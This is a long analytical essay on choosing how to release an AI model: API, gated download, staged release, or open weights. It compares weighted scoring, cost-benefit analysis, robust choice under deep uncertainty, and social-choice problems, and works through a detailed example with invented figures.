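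This condition concerns people's preferences, so it can hold even when the criteria are causally linked. Opening a model's weights may increase both access and attacks, but people can still prefer more access whatever the level of attacks, and fewer attacks whatever the level of access. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a 2024 supplement to the British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, sets a stricter condition, that the criteria have no causal link between them. Safety and accessibility would probably fail it, because attackers are among the people who gain access. Dodgson and colleagues ask only for independent preferences, which is all the theory requires.

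If preferences on two criteria do depend on each other, the developer can merge the criteria, for instance by scoring "audits that researchers could afford to carry out". It can also multiply scores instead of adding them, so that a very low score on one criterion greatly lowers the overall score. A safety threshold is often a simpler solution. People may give no credit for access to a catastrophically dangerous model, but once the developer has ruled out such models, they may value access independently of the remaining risk.

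Weighted scoring suits decisions that mix measurements with expert judgements, as most release decisions do. It also leaves a record that critics can compare with the final decision. In the 1980s analysts scored five possible sites for American nuclear waste, but the government chose to investigate the sites ranked first, third and fifth. Critics could see that it had departed from its own analysis. Congress investigated, and opponents filed 46 lawsuits.

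### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis expresses every effect in money and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The developer needs a value for each attack, each user and each new product, usually based on market prices or on what people would pay. The developer also needs probabilities for uncertain effects.

Suppose the average attack costs $2 million and a year's access is worth $15 to each user. The API then produces $30 million in benefits and $20 million in harm, for a net gain of $10 million. The gated download would have a net gain of $13 million, and open weights would have a net loss of $5 million. If the average attack cost only $1 million, open weights would be the best option, with a net gain of $35 million.

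Unlike the scores above, these figures also show whether the developer should release the model at all. The API's 60 points only compare it with the other two options. If access were worth $4 a person, the API would still score 100 for safety, but every option would lose money and the developer should keep the model private.

The British Treasury relies on cost-benefit analysis partly for this reason. Under its supplement, officials may use multi-criteria analysis to narrow a long list of options, but must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. This works reasonably well for roads and hospitals, whose costs and benefits officials have studied for decades.

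Open-weight AI has no comparable record. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of its economic benefits and looked to related fields instead. One estimate is that open science contributes €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and another is that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Neither figure measures what a particular model would add if its weights were public. Even past savings are hard to estimate, and Nagle and Yue's highest figure for what open models saved customers in 2025 was more than three times their lowest.

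Rare disasters are even harder to price. Suppose open release would bring benefits of $100 million but might enable a pandemic costing $10 trillion. If the chance of that pandemic is one in a million, the expected harm is $10 million and the developer should release the model openly. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the developer should not. No test can currently distinguish between these two probabilities, so the result would depend mostly on which one the analyst chose.

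Cost-benefit analysis fits best when the main effects are common and have credible prices, such as savings on API fees or the cost of ordinary fraud. For other effects, a developer can at least work out how large a probability or price would have to be to change the decision, and judge whether that value is plausible.

### Robust choice under deep uncertainty

Uncertainty is deep when people cannot settle on the probabilities. For example, they may disagree about whether open weights help attackers more than defenders, and be unable to resolve this before the developer has to decide. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, recommends looking for an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures instead of the best option for one forecast. Analysts use computer models to test each option against a wide range of futures and find the conditions in which it fails, and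 can then improve or replace it. People who disagree about the future may still agree on a choice this way.

Once the results are in, the developer can use one of several rules to choose between the options. The most cautious is maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative. Minimax regret is usually less extreme. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. The developer chooses the option whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

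In the example, suppose nobody knows whether an attack will cost $0.5 million, $2 million or $5 million. The table shows the net benefit of each option in millions of dollars:

| Option | Attacks cost $0.5 million | Attacks cost $2 million | Attacks cost $5 million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| API | 25 | 10 | −20 | 30 |
| Gated download | 37 | 13 | −35 | 35 |
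| Open weights | 55 | −5 | −125 | 125 |

Maximin selects not releasing the model, because every other option might cause a loss. Minimax regret selects the API, whose largest regret is $30 million. That regret occurs if attacks cost little and the developer could have gained $55 million by publishing the weights. Cost-benefit analysis had selected the gated download, but only under the assumption that attacks cost $2 million.

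*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret on a much larger scale. The researchers built 100 versions of an economic model of climate change, used them to produce possible policies, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the versions. They averaged over ordinary uncertainties within each version and used regret only for disagreements about how the model should work. A developer could likewise use probabilities for things it can estimate, such as how many customers will sign up, and regret for disputes, such as whether defenders will keep up with attackers.

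Minimax regret doesn't need probabilities, but it depends heavily on which futures and options people include. If someone adds a future in which attacks cost $10 million, the API's largest regret rises to $70 million and not releasing the model becomes the best choice. If the developer instead removes the option of not releasing from the original table, the gated download becomes the best choice. People who can't agree on probabilities may therefore argue about which futures are plausible enough to include. That argument can be easier, because each side only has to show that a future is plausible.

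Robust methods are most useful when they lead to a better option. Suppose the developer starts with the API, learns within six months how much attacks cost, and switches to the best option for the rest of the year. If attacks are cheap, it gains $12.5 million from the API and then $27.5 million from open weights. The total of $40 million is $15 million less than if it had published the weights at once. Its regret is smaller in the other two futures, so the maximum regret of this staged release is $15 million, half that of the API alone. Staging works because a developer can withdraw an API but not published weights.

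A plan like this needs signposts, which are conditions the developer agrees in advance to monitor and act on. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments revisit their plans whenever events cross one. It also suggests favouring measures that are valuable in many futures or provide cheap protection against the worst ones. Better monitoring of attacks probably meets both criteria, since it would help whether the developer eventually opened the model or withdrew it.

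### Choosing a method

A developer should use the least demanding method that settles the choice. It can start by dropping options that another option dominates and options that exceed a safety limit. The order of these two steps doesn't matter, because an option that dominates another is at least as safe, so if it exceeds the limit, the other does too.

If several options remain, the next method should depend on what people still disagree about. When they broadly accept the estimates but value the goods differently, the developer should use weighted scoring and try each side's weights. When the main effects have credible prices and probabilities, it should use cost-benefit analysis, which can also show that no release is worthwhile. When the answer depends on probabilities that nobody can defend, it should look for a robust option, preferably one it can change later.

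## Why the four goods resist a common scale

Weighted scoring and cost-benefit analysis both need a rate of exchange between goods, such as how many people must gain access to a model to make up for one extra attack. Many people can't name such a rate, and some think trying to is a mistake. Part of the difficulty is philosophical and would remain even if everyone knew exactly what each release would do. The rest comes from overlapping criteria, missing evidence and conflicts between people.

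### Ranking options without a common unit

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and apparently it doesn't. *Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Raz called such options incommensurable, meaning that nobody can rank them.

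Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this reasoning the small-improvement argument and states it generally. Suppose A is neither better nor worse than B, and an improved version of A, called A+, is still not better than B. Then A and B can't be equally good, because if they were, A+ would be better than B.

The argument fits release decisions well. Suppose a panel is choosing between an API and open weights, and open weights would add 30 attacks a year but reach 3 million more people. After long discussion, the panel finds neither option better. The developer then discovers that it can offer the API to another 1,000 people. This improves the API, but few members would now judge it better than open weights.

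One reply is that one option is better and the panel doesn't know which. This is often true of release decisions, because nobody knows how many attacks to expect. Chang doubts that ignorance explains every hard case. Someone who has just tasted a coffee and a tea knows all they need to judge which tastes better to them. They may still find neither better, and may not find a slightly more fragrant tea better than the coffee either. A panel with a perfect forecast of attacks and users might likewise remain undecided. Another reply, from the philosopher John Broome, is that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. More research can reduce the panel's ignorance, but it can't settle these borderline cases.

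Some releases can still be ranked without a common scale. Chang's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject distinguishes having no common unit from being unable to compare. One option can be better than another "without being better by 2.34 units". Mozart was more creative than a very bad painter, although music and painting share no unit of creativity. Likewise, a release that reaches 5 million people and enables one minor attack is better than one that reaches 5,000 people and enables 500 serious attacks.

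Chang builds on such easy cases by supposing that the bad artist improves in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Mozart can be compared with the bad artist, and no single step seems large enough to change that, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang concludes that if neither is better and they aren't equal, they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, though Chang denies that it has the same flaw.

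A developer can work with a range of rates instead of a single one. In the invented example used for weighted scoring, the gated download is the best option if preventing one attack is worth as much as giving access to between about 83,000 and 167,000 people. A panel that agrees only on a range from 90,000 to 150,000 can therefore choose it without a more precise figure. If the panel's range runs from 50,000 to 250,000, each option is best at some rate within it, so the panel can't rank them. Another 1,000 API users would not change that, just as a slightly better legal career did not settle Raz's example.

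The panel still has to choose. On one view of rational choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the economist Amartya Sen, it may choose any option that is not worse than another. But a developer following this rule might replace an API that includes a research programme with a gated download, then replace that with an API that has no research programme. If the gated download is on a par with both APIs, the developer can justify each switch, but it ends up with a worse option than it started with. Broome answers that someone who returns to a rejected option must repudiate the earlier choice. A developer can apply this by recording what it gave up and why, so that a later team has to explain any reversal.

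### Counting one benefit twice

Transparency is partly valuable in itself and partly a means to other goods, so scoring it alongside those goods can count the same benefit twice. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, illustrates this problem using the example of a pipeline. Preventing accidents is a means to saving lives and protecting the environment, so a company that scores accident prevention alongside those two goals counts the same benefit twice.

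The mistake can reverse a release decision. Suppose a developer compares an ordinary API with one that gives outside auditors deep access. The audits would prevent four attacks a year, but their cost would raise prices and drive away 300,000 users. The developer's group gives 50 points to keeping those users and 40 to preventing the attacks, so the ordinary API wins. Then someone adds transparency as a separate criterion and gives it 40 points because audits prevent attacks. The audited API now wins by 80 points to 50 because the group has counted the same prevented attacks twice.

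To separate ends from means, the group can keep asking "Why is that important?" until the answer is that the thing matters for its own sake. The question comes from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly, according to Enthumema's *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018). Applied to transparency, it might give these answers:

| Benefit of letting outsiders inspect a model | Why it is important | Where to count it |
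|---|---|---|
| Auditors find flaws that the developer missed | Fewer people come to harm | Safety |
| Customers learn which languages the model handles badly | They can choose a model they can use | Accessibility |
| Researchers learn how the model works | They build better models and tools | Innovation |
| People whom the model has harmed can find out why | They are owed an explanation, whatever follows from it | Transparency |

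Existing lists of benefits and risks need the same sorting before anyone adds them up. CSET groups the effects of open models under five priorities: research and innovation, national security, visibility and oversight, safety, and a balanced distribution of power in industry. It lists the developer's inability to see how people use an open model as a risk under both visibility and safety, and wider participation in research as a benefit under both innovation and the distribution of power. CSET warns readers not to judge a priority by its number of entries, which is good advice because the list describes several points of view.

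Sometimes a developer can measure a means but not the benefit it produces. For example, it may know how many audits each release option allows but not how many attacks those audits would prevent. It can then use the number of audits as a stand-in for the benefit, provided it doesn't also count that benefit in its safety estimate.

### When one good changes the value of another

Weighted scoring requires independent preferences, but the value of access often depends on safety, because people gain less from a model they can't trust. Suppose each user would gain $15 a year from a medical assistant with reliable safeguards against dangerous advice. Without them, users would have to check every answer, and each would gain only $5. The total benefits in millions of dollars would be:

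| | Unreliable safeguards | Reliable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million users | 10 | 30 |
| 5 million users | 25 | 75 |

Better safeguards alone add $20 million to the worst case's $10 million, and more users alone add $15 million. Together they bring the total to $75 million, not the $45 million reached by adding the separate gains, because the extra 3 million users also benefit from the safeguards. In this example, the remedy is to merge the criteria and score the total benefit to users, while counting harm to everyone else separately.

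A developer can look for interactions by asking its panel how many extra attacks it would accept in exchange for a million more users, first for a model with strong safeguards and then for one with weak safeguards. If the answers differ, a single weight can't represent both. The difference may not matter if all the options have similar safeguards, since adding weighted scores can still be a good approximation over a narrow range.

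Some apparent interactions between the goods disappear once the developer separates ends from means. Publishing details of a flaw in a hosted model helps its users, because the developer can fix the flaw for everyone. Publishing the same details about an open-weight model may help attackers, since many users will never install the fix. This difference belongs in the safety estimate, because only the number of attacks has changed. People may value an honest explanation equally in both cases, so transparency need not be counted as good in one and bad in the other.

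### Rare catastrophes and fat tails

A developer can estimate what customers save on API fees, but it has no record of pandemics caused by published weights. If it counts the savings and leaves the pandemic risk blank, it treats that risk as zero. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, objects to the same omission in climate economics, where analysts often leave out the most extreme outcomes because their probabilities are small and uncertain.

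Those outcomes can dominate an expected value. The table below uses invented figures in which each loss is ten times larger than the one above it. Its yearly probability is 100 times smaller in one version and only five times smaller in the other.

| Loss | Probability, falling quickly | Expected loss | Probability, falling slowly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
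| $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 1 in 50 | $200,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 250 | $400,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | $100 | 1 in 1,250 | $800,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | $10 | 1 in 6,250 | $1.6 million |

The expected losses add up to about $111,000 in the first version and $3.1 million in the second. In the second, the rarest event makes up more than half the total, and a sixth row would double that total again. In either case, twenty years of records might well contain no loss above $1 million, so the developer could not tell from them which version was true.

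Weitzman calls a tail "fat" if the probability of events falls more slowly than exponentially as they get more extreme. Uncertainty about how a system works tends to produce fat tails, because past data contain much less information about extreme outcomes than about common ones. Weitzman proved, in the "dismal theorem", that the expected loss can be infinite if the tail is fat, possible losses have no limit and people strongly fear ruin. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to put a number on how bad the worst catastrophe would be, and the answer depends heavily on that number. In one of Weitzman's examples, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending disaster.

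The theorem is mainly about climate change, but Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might be comparable. In 2009 he considered climate change the most worrying of them. Misuse of a published model could also have a fat tail, because nobody has enough experience to set a firm upper limit on the damage.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs special assumptions. In a simplified version, c is what people have left to consume, and the probability density near zero is proportional to cᵏ, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. A number α, greater than 1, measures how strongly people dislike risk. Expected utility is finite only if

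k + 2 − α > 0

With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1 and the expected value exists. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and there is no finite expected value. A fat tail alone is therefore not enough to make the expected loss unlimited. If both versions of the table above continued in the same pattern, both would have fat tails, but only the second would have an unlimited expected loss.

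The strongest assumptions also lead to absurd choices. Nordhaus imagines a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If losing everything is infinitely bad, they should pay even when the probability of an impact is 1 in 10²⁰. By the same reasoning, no developer could publish a model with any chance of ending civilisation. Weitzman accepts that the principle might "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and recommends judging each case separately.

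Withholding a model can also create risks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong rule against creating risks is paralysing because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some. Withholding a model may leave defenders unable to find a flaw in a power grid. If releasing it could also lead to catastrophe, a rule against risking catastrophe forbids both releasing and withholding it.

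The decision depends on how the options differ. Nordhaus points out that if no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect which policy is best. Similarly, if several open-weight models already have a dangerous capability, most of the fat tail exists whether or not a developer publishes another, so it isn't part of the marginal risk of publishing. This argument is much weaker for the first open model with a new capability.

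Nordhaus also suggests a practical test and illustrates it with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners work out the best rule while ignoring earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for rarer and rarer ones. If the best rule soon stops changing, they can rely on it. A developer can apply the same test to an open release that would bring benefits of $2 million a year. If probabilities fall quickly, as in the first version of the table, publishing is the better choice at every cutoff. If they fall slowly, publishing looks better when the developer ignores anything rarer than 1 in 1,000, because the expected loss is then $700,000. At a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $3.1 million and publishing looks worse. When the answer keeps changing, a developer should rely on a safety threshold or a robust option instead of an expected value.

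Some disagreement will remain after the test. Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities people should consider when making political decisions. Weitzman (2011) also cared less about the technical details than about the simple ideas behind them.

### Who gains, who bears the risk and who agreed

A total can hide the fact that some people gain while others lose. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, a 2025 draft, Nobel and colleagues ask who benefits from AI and who bears responsibility when it fails. In their examples, the people who benefit from open models are mostly not the people who are harmed. In a Boston hospital, Meta's Llama 3.1 suggested diagnoses for complex cases about as well as leading proprietary AI, and it could do so while protecting patients' data. Criminals built WormGPT on another open model, GPT-J, and used it to write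 malware and convincing phishing emails that cost victims money.

The invented figures below compare two releases that produce the same total, in millions of dollars a year:

| Group | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40 | 5 |
| Users | 30 | 75 |
| People harmed by attacks | −20 | −30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Publishing a model's weights, rather than offering access through an API, moves most of the developer's gain to users and increases the losses of people who may never have used the model. Cost-benefit analysis still treats the two options as equal if the totals are the same. Someone who wants to spread the benefits of AI widely will favour open weights, while someone who wants to protect bystanders will favour the API. A developer should therefore publish the figures for each group as well as the total.

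Economists often defend adding up gains and losses with an argument that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks made in 1939. If the winners gain more than the losers lose, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In practice they rarely do, and how a model is released affects whether they can. A developer that sells access through an API could add a small charge to every request and pay the money into a fund for victims. If it lets anyone download the weights instead, it has no such source of income and often can't tell whether its model was involved in an attack.

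A separate objection is that a release can put people at risk without their consent. Customers accept a developer's terms of service, but a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image never agreed to anything. Compensation might make up for that person's loss without making it right to impose the risk. Yet requiring consent from everyone at risk would let any one of them veto a release, and no developer could obtain consent from them all. It would also take no account of people who never agreed to go without a model that could have protected them.

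A more workable test is whether the developer could justify its choice to the people most affected. The choice is easier to justify if those people also stand to gain, if the developer has taken reasonable steps to protect them, and if no other option would achieve nearly as much at less risk to them. Many people also think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, someone harmed by a published model has a stronger complaint than someone harmed by a flaw that a withheld model might have found. Others reject this distinction, and better estimates of harm would not settle the disagreement.

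### Disputes about facts and disputes about weights

When the evidence is uncertain, people often focus on the benefits or risks related to the issue they already prioritize. CSET makes this observation about the debate without citing a survey, but it is plausible. A security official and a start-up founder may read the same inconclusive study and become more confident in opposite views.

People with the same priority can reach different conclusions about release because they disagree about facts. CSET notes that some people who put safety first favour open models because more people can find and fix flaws in them. Some who put innovation first think openness achieves less than its supporters claim, because many researchers lack the chips and data to use the models.

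To find out whether two sides disagree about the estimates or about how much each good matters, a developer can ask both to accept the same estimates. Suppose open weights would reach 3 million more people than an API and add 30 attacks a year. The official thinks preventing one attack is worth as much as giving 200,000 people access, and the founder puts the figure at 50,000. Publishing the weights gives 100,000 more people access for each added attack, so the official prefers the API and the founder prefers open weights. They disagree about how much safety matters relative to access, and further study of attacks would not show that either is mistaken.

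Evidence could still end their dispute over what to do. If open weights turned out to add only ten attacks, publishing would give 300,000 extra people access per added attack, and both would favour it. If they added 80 attacks, the figure would fall to 37,500 and both would choose the API. Research is most valuable when it could change an estimate enough for both to make the same choice, even though they weigh the goods differently.

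The weight people give each good can also influence their estimates of the facts. Someone who dislikes open release may give a high estimate of the number of attacks without intending to mislead anyone. One precaution is to collect the estimates before discussing weights, and to ask each person what result would change their estimate. Another is to let security specialists estimate the number of attacks and a wider group decide how much they matter.

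### Combining conflicting rankings

If people can't agree on weights, they might rank the options and vote. Suppose three groups of equal size rank them as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | API | Gated download | Open weights |
| Large hospitals | Gated download | Open weights | API |
| Independent researchers | Open weights | API | Gated download |

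The hospitals want to run the model themselves. The researchers would like the weights, but they prefer an API that anyone can use over a gated download that only a few can get. Of the three groups, two prefer the API to the gated download, two prefer the gated download to open weights, and two prefer open weights to the API. Each option therefore loses a majority vote against one of the others, so voting between pairs produces no winner.

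In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting rule can't remove this difficulty entirely. Suppose two or more people may rank three or more options in any order. Arrow wanted a rule that always turns their rankings into one consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should place it higher. The group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences should always decide the result. Arrow showed that no rule meets all these conditions.

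The conflict in the theorem arises only because the voting rule has to work for every possible set of rankings, so the theorem doesn't show that groups can't make reasonable decisions or that every voting rule is equally bad. People's preferences are often simpler. If everyone has a favourite point on the line from restricted to open and likes options less the further those options are from that point, majority voting between pairs gives a consistent result. In the example, the researchers break this pattern by ranking the middle option, the gated download, last. If they ranked it second, it would beat both the API and open weights by two groups to one.

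Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use the order in which people rank the options and ignore how much they care. Weighted scoring avoids the theorem by counting how strongly each person prefers one option to another, but people then need a way to compare one person's strong preference with another's mild one. They may disagree about that as much as about the release.

Arrow's theorem applies to criteria as well as people, so the four goods can be treated as four voters. Suppose a developer knows how the options rank on safety, accessibility, transparency and innovation, but refuses to say how much any difference matters. Under any rule that met Arrow's other conditions, the ranking on one good would always determine the result. A developer that wants to give weight to all four therefore needs some information about the size of the differences. A rough range of rates can be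 enough. For example, a range of 90,000 to 150,000 people for each prevented attack was sufficient to select the gated download.

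## A worked comparison of four release options

A hypothetical developer has a model nearly as capable as the best available and is considering four ways to release it. Under vetted access, only defenders the developer has checked can use the model, through an interface. With a general API, any paying customer can use it. In a staged release, the developer starts with the general API and publishes the weights after six months, unless tests or monitored use reveal a serious new danger first. The fourth option is to publish the weights now. All figures for this model are illustrative, not estimates for a real one.

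### Estimates, scores and totals

The developer estimates what each option would do over its first two years.

| Option | Serious attacks added per year | People who could use the model | Checks outsiders could run without permission, out of ten | New products and studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| General API | 10 | 3 million | 2 | 500 |
| Staged release | 30 | 4.5 million | 8 | 850 |
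| Weights now | 50 | 5 million | 10 | 1,000 |

The staged release is six months of API access followed by 18 months of open weights. Averaging the two gives 4.5 million people, eight checks, 875 products and studies, and 40 attacks. The developer lowers 875 to 850 because some teams will give up waiting, and 40 to 30 because defenders can use the six months to fix flaws. It assumes the weights come out on time, so these figures leave out the option value of being able to stop.

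No option dominates another. The developer's panel gives safety a swing weight of 0.40, accessibility 0.20, transparency 0.15 and innovation 0.25. The safety weight is for preventing 50 attacks a year and the accessibility weight is for reaching about 5 million people, so the panel values preventing one attack a year as much as giving about 200,000 people access.

| Option | Safety | Accessibility | Transparency | Innovation | Weighted total |
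|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| General API | 80 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 59.5 |
| Staged release | 40 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 67.25 |
| Weights now | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

The staged release scores highest, by about seven points. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024) explains that only the differences between totals are meaningful, because zero on each scale represents the worst option considered. It would therefore be wrong to call the staged release 68% better than vetted access.

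If the developer had never thought of the staged release, publishing the weights now would have beaten the API by half a point.

### Changing the weights

To find out how much the result depends on the weight for safety, the developer can vary that weight and keep the other three in proportion. With a safety weight of w, an option's total is

total = w × safety score + (1 − w) × average of its other scores

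The average, weighted by the panel's proportions of 20, 15 and 25, is 0 for vetted access, 45.8 for the API, 85.4 for the staged release and 100 for publishing the weights now. Publishing now and the staged release tie when 100(1 − w) = 40w + 85.4(1 − w), so w is about 0.27. The other ties are calculated in the same way.

| Safety weight | Best option | Access that would make up for one extra attack |
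|---|---|---|
| Below 0.27 | Weights now | Fewer than about 110,000 people |
| 0.27 to 0.50 | Staged release | 110,000 to 300,000 people |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | General API | 300,000 to 690,000 people |
| Above 0.70 | Vetted access | More than 690,000 people |

Each option ranks first under some choice of weights. The staged release suits any panel whose members all choose weights between 0.30 and 0.45. If their weights range from 0.20 to 0.60, each member can still see what rate of trade-off their preferred option requires.

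Weighting the four goods equally tilts the comparison towards openness, because three of them favour it. Safety gets a weight of 0.25, and publishing now wins by 75 points to 73.75. A longer list of benefits would tilt the result further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists four benefits of open weights: oversight, research, wider adoption and innovation, and a broader distribution of power. Anyone who scored all four alongside safety, with equal weights, would cut safety's weight to 0.20 without having discussed how much an attack matters.

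### Changing the scores

The estimates should be tested in the same way as the weights, starting with those based on guesses. The developer assumed that defenders would use the six months well. If they achieved nothing, the staged release would add 40 attacks a year instead of 30, and its total would drop to 59.25, just behind the API and "weights now" options. Those three options would then be within a point of each other, and only 3% fewer attacks after publication would put the staged release back in first place.

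Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that a typical defender is protected before attackers obtain a comparable model and before the weights come out:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the wait in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (λ = 0.95). A six-month wait succeeds 60% of the time. If attackers needed only three months on average, the chance would fall to 37%, and an endless wait would raise it only to 38%. The formula describes early access for selected defenders, so it fits a general API only if the API's safeguards keep attackers from getting the same help.

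The transparency column may also count a benefit twice. If the panel valued outside checks only for preventing attacks, which the safety estimates already include, transparency should be left out of the calculation. The API then wins, 66.5 to 65.0.

### How removing an option can reverse a ranking

Suppose the panel chooses a safety weight of 0.45, then learns that it has no staff to check applicants and drops the vetted access option. An analyst rescales the scores so that the best remaining option on each criterion gets 100 and the worst gets 0, but does not change the weights.

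| Calculation | Staged release | General API | Weights now |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four options | 65.0 | 61.2 | 55.0 |
| Without vetted access, new scales, old weights | 62.6 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Without vetted access, new scales, adjusted weights | 60.4 | 54.7 | 45.3 |

With vetted access removed, the API ranks below releasing the weights, although neither option has changed. Vetted access was the worst option for accessibility, so it set the bottom of that scale. Without it, the scale runs from 3 million people to 5 million, and a difference of 2 million gets as many points as a difference of 5 million did before. The weight given to accessibility was set for the old range and is too large for the new one.

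To correct the weights, the analyst multiplies each one by the fraction of the old range that remains (0.8 for safety, 0.4 for accessibility, 0.8 for transparency and 0.5 for innovation), then scales them to add up to 1 again. Safety's weight rises to about 0.55, and the API regains its lead over the "weights now" option. The staged release stayed first throughout in this case. If the original safety weight had been 0.55, the API would have won 64.6 to 60.4 without the analyst's mistake, and the staged release would have won 60.3 to 55.0 with it.

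Decision analysts call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who showed that in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular scoring method, adding a near-copy of an option or a dominated option could reorder the others. Some form of rank reversal affects virtually every multi-criteria method, according to *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023).

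Two of that method's defenders, Saaty and Vargas, replied that a reversal can be legitimate because a different set of options may change the decision itself. For example, if the developer can't check applicants for vetted access, it may also struggle to keep banned customers off its API, so the API's safety score should fall. But the developer should change that estimate openly, because a spreadsheet's automatic rescaling doesn't reflect any new information about the API.

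Experts have disagreed about whether the choice of scale affects the ranking. In *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Martin and Mazzotta (2018) scored four options on four equally weighted criteria. One option came first when the scales ran from the worst possible result to the best possible one, and another came first when they ran from the worst to the best result among the four options. Martin and Mazzotta concluded that the British government's manual was wrong to expect the same ranking from both. The manual is right if people adjust the weights to fit the new ranges, but Martin and Mazzotta kept the weights equal.

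People rarely adjust the weights enough. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews experiments that measured this adjustment on an index from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Two of the studies averaged 0.34. In Monat's example, a buyer choosing between three cars priced from $15,900 to $16,100 gives price 70% of the weight. On scales stretched to fit those cars, the cheapest wins easily, although it saves the buyer at most $200 and is worst or tied for worst on everything else. With fully adjusted weights, the most expensive car beats it by about 8.2 points to 1.8.

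Monat would avoid the problem by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, based on what the decision-maker considers very good and very bad. *PEJWAK* (2026), which tests a new scoring method, also finds that fixed ends prevent this kind of reversal if the weights stay fixed too. For example, a developer could decide before listing any options that its safety scale runs from 0 to 50 added attacks. If it also set the weights for that range, it could then add or drop options without changing the other scores.

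### If an equivalent open model already exists

So far only the weights and the list of options have changed. Now suppose that another company has already published the weights of an equally capable model. Most attackers can use that one, so the API adds one attack a year, the staged release three and weights now five. On the original scale, the safety scores converge:

| Option | Safety score before | Safety score after | Total before | Total after |
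|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| General API | 80 | 98 | 59.5 | 66.7 |
| Staged release | 40 | 94 | 67.25 | 88.85 |
| Weights now | 0 | 90 | 60 | 96 |

Publishing is now the best option, although the panel members value safety as much as before. An analyst who rescaled the safety scores to fit the new figures, so that 100 meant no attacks and 0 meant five, would miss this change. The safety scores would again be 100, 80, 40 and 0, and the staged release would again rank first under the old weights.

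The result is still too favourable to publishing, because it assumes that the other company's model removes the added risk but not the added benefit. If the gains in accessibility, transparency and innovation also shrank to a tenth, the original ranking would return. Those gains must keep more than about 18% of their original size for publishing now to stay ahead. Transparency probably shrinks least, since studying one company's model reveals little about another's. If transparency kept its full value and everything else fell to a tenth, publishing now would still come out ahead.

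Whether an existing model is equivalent also depends on the attacker. A model that needs 64 specialised chips may be a good substitute for a hostile state but useless to a small gang, which is why Commey separates these groups. If a state already has a comparable model, restricting a new one doesn't remove the state's ability, and it may leave defenders with worse tools. Restriction is then justified only if the other misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh the loss to defenders. Small-time attackers usually have fewer substitutes, so open weights may give them nearly the full benefit of the new model.

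### Adding a safety limit

Under the original estimates, without the rival model, a developer that refuses any option adding more than 20 attacks a year would reject both the staged release and the weights option. Of the two that remain, the API scores 59.5 and vetted access scores 40, so the developer would choose the API, which came third in the weighted comparison.

Without a limit, the panel would choose the API only if it gave safety a weight between about 0.50 and 0.70. A panel that sets a weight of 0.40 and a limit of 20 is therefore placing two different values on the same attacks. Unless harm rises steeply above 20, one of these numbers is wrong. With a limit of 35, only releasing the weights now would have been excluded, and the staged release would have won.

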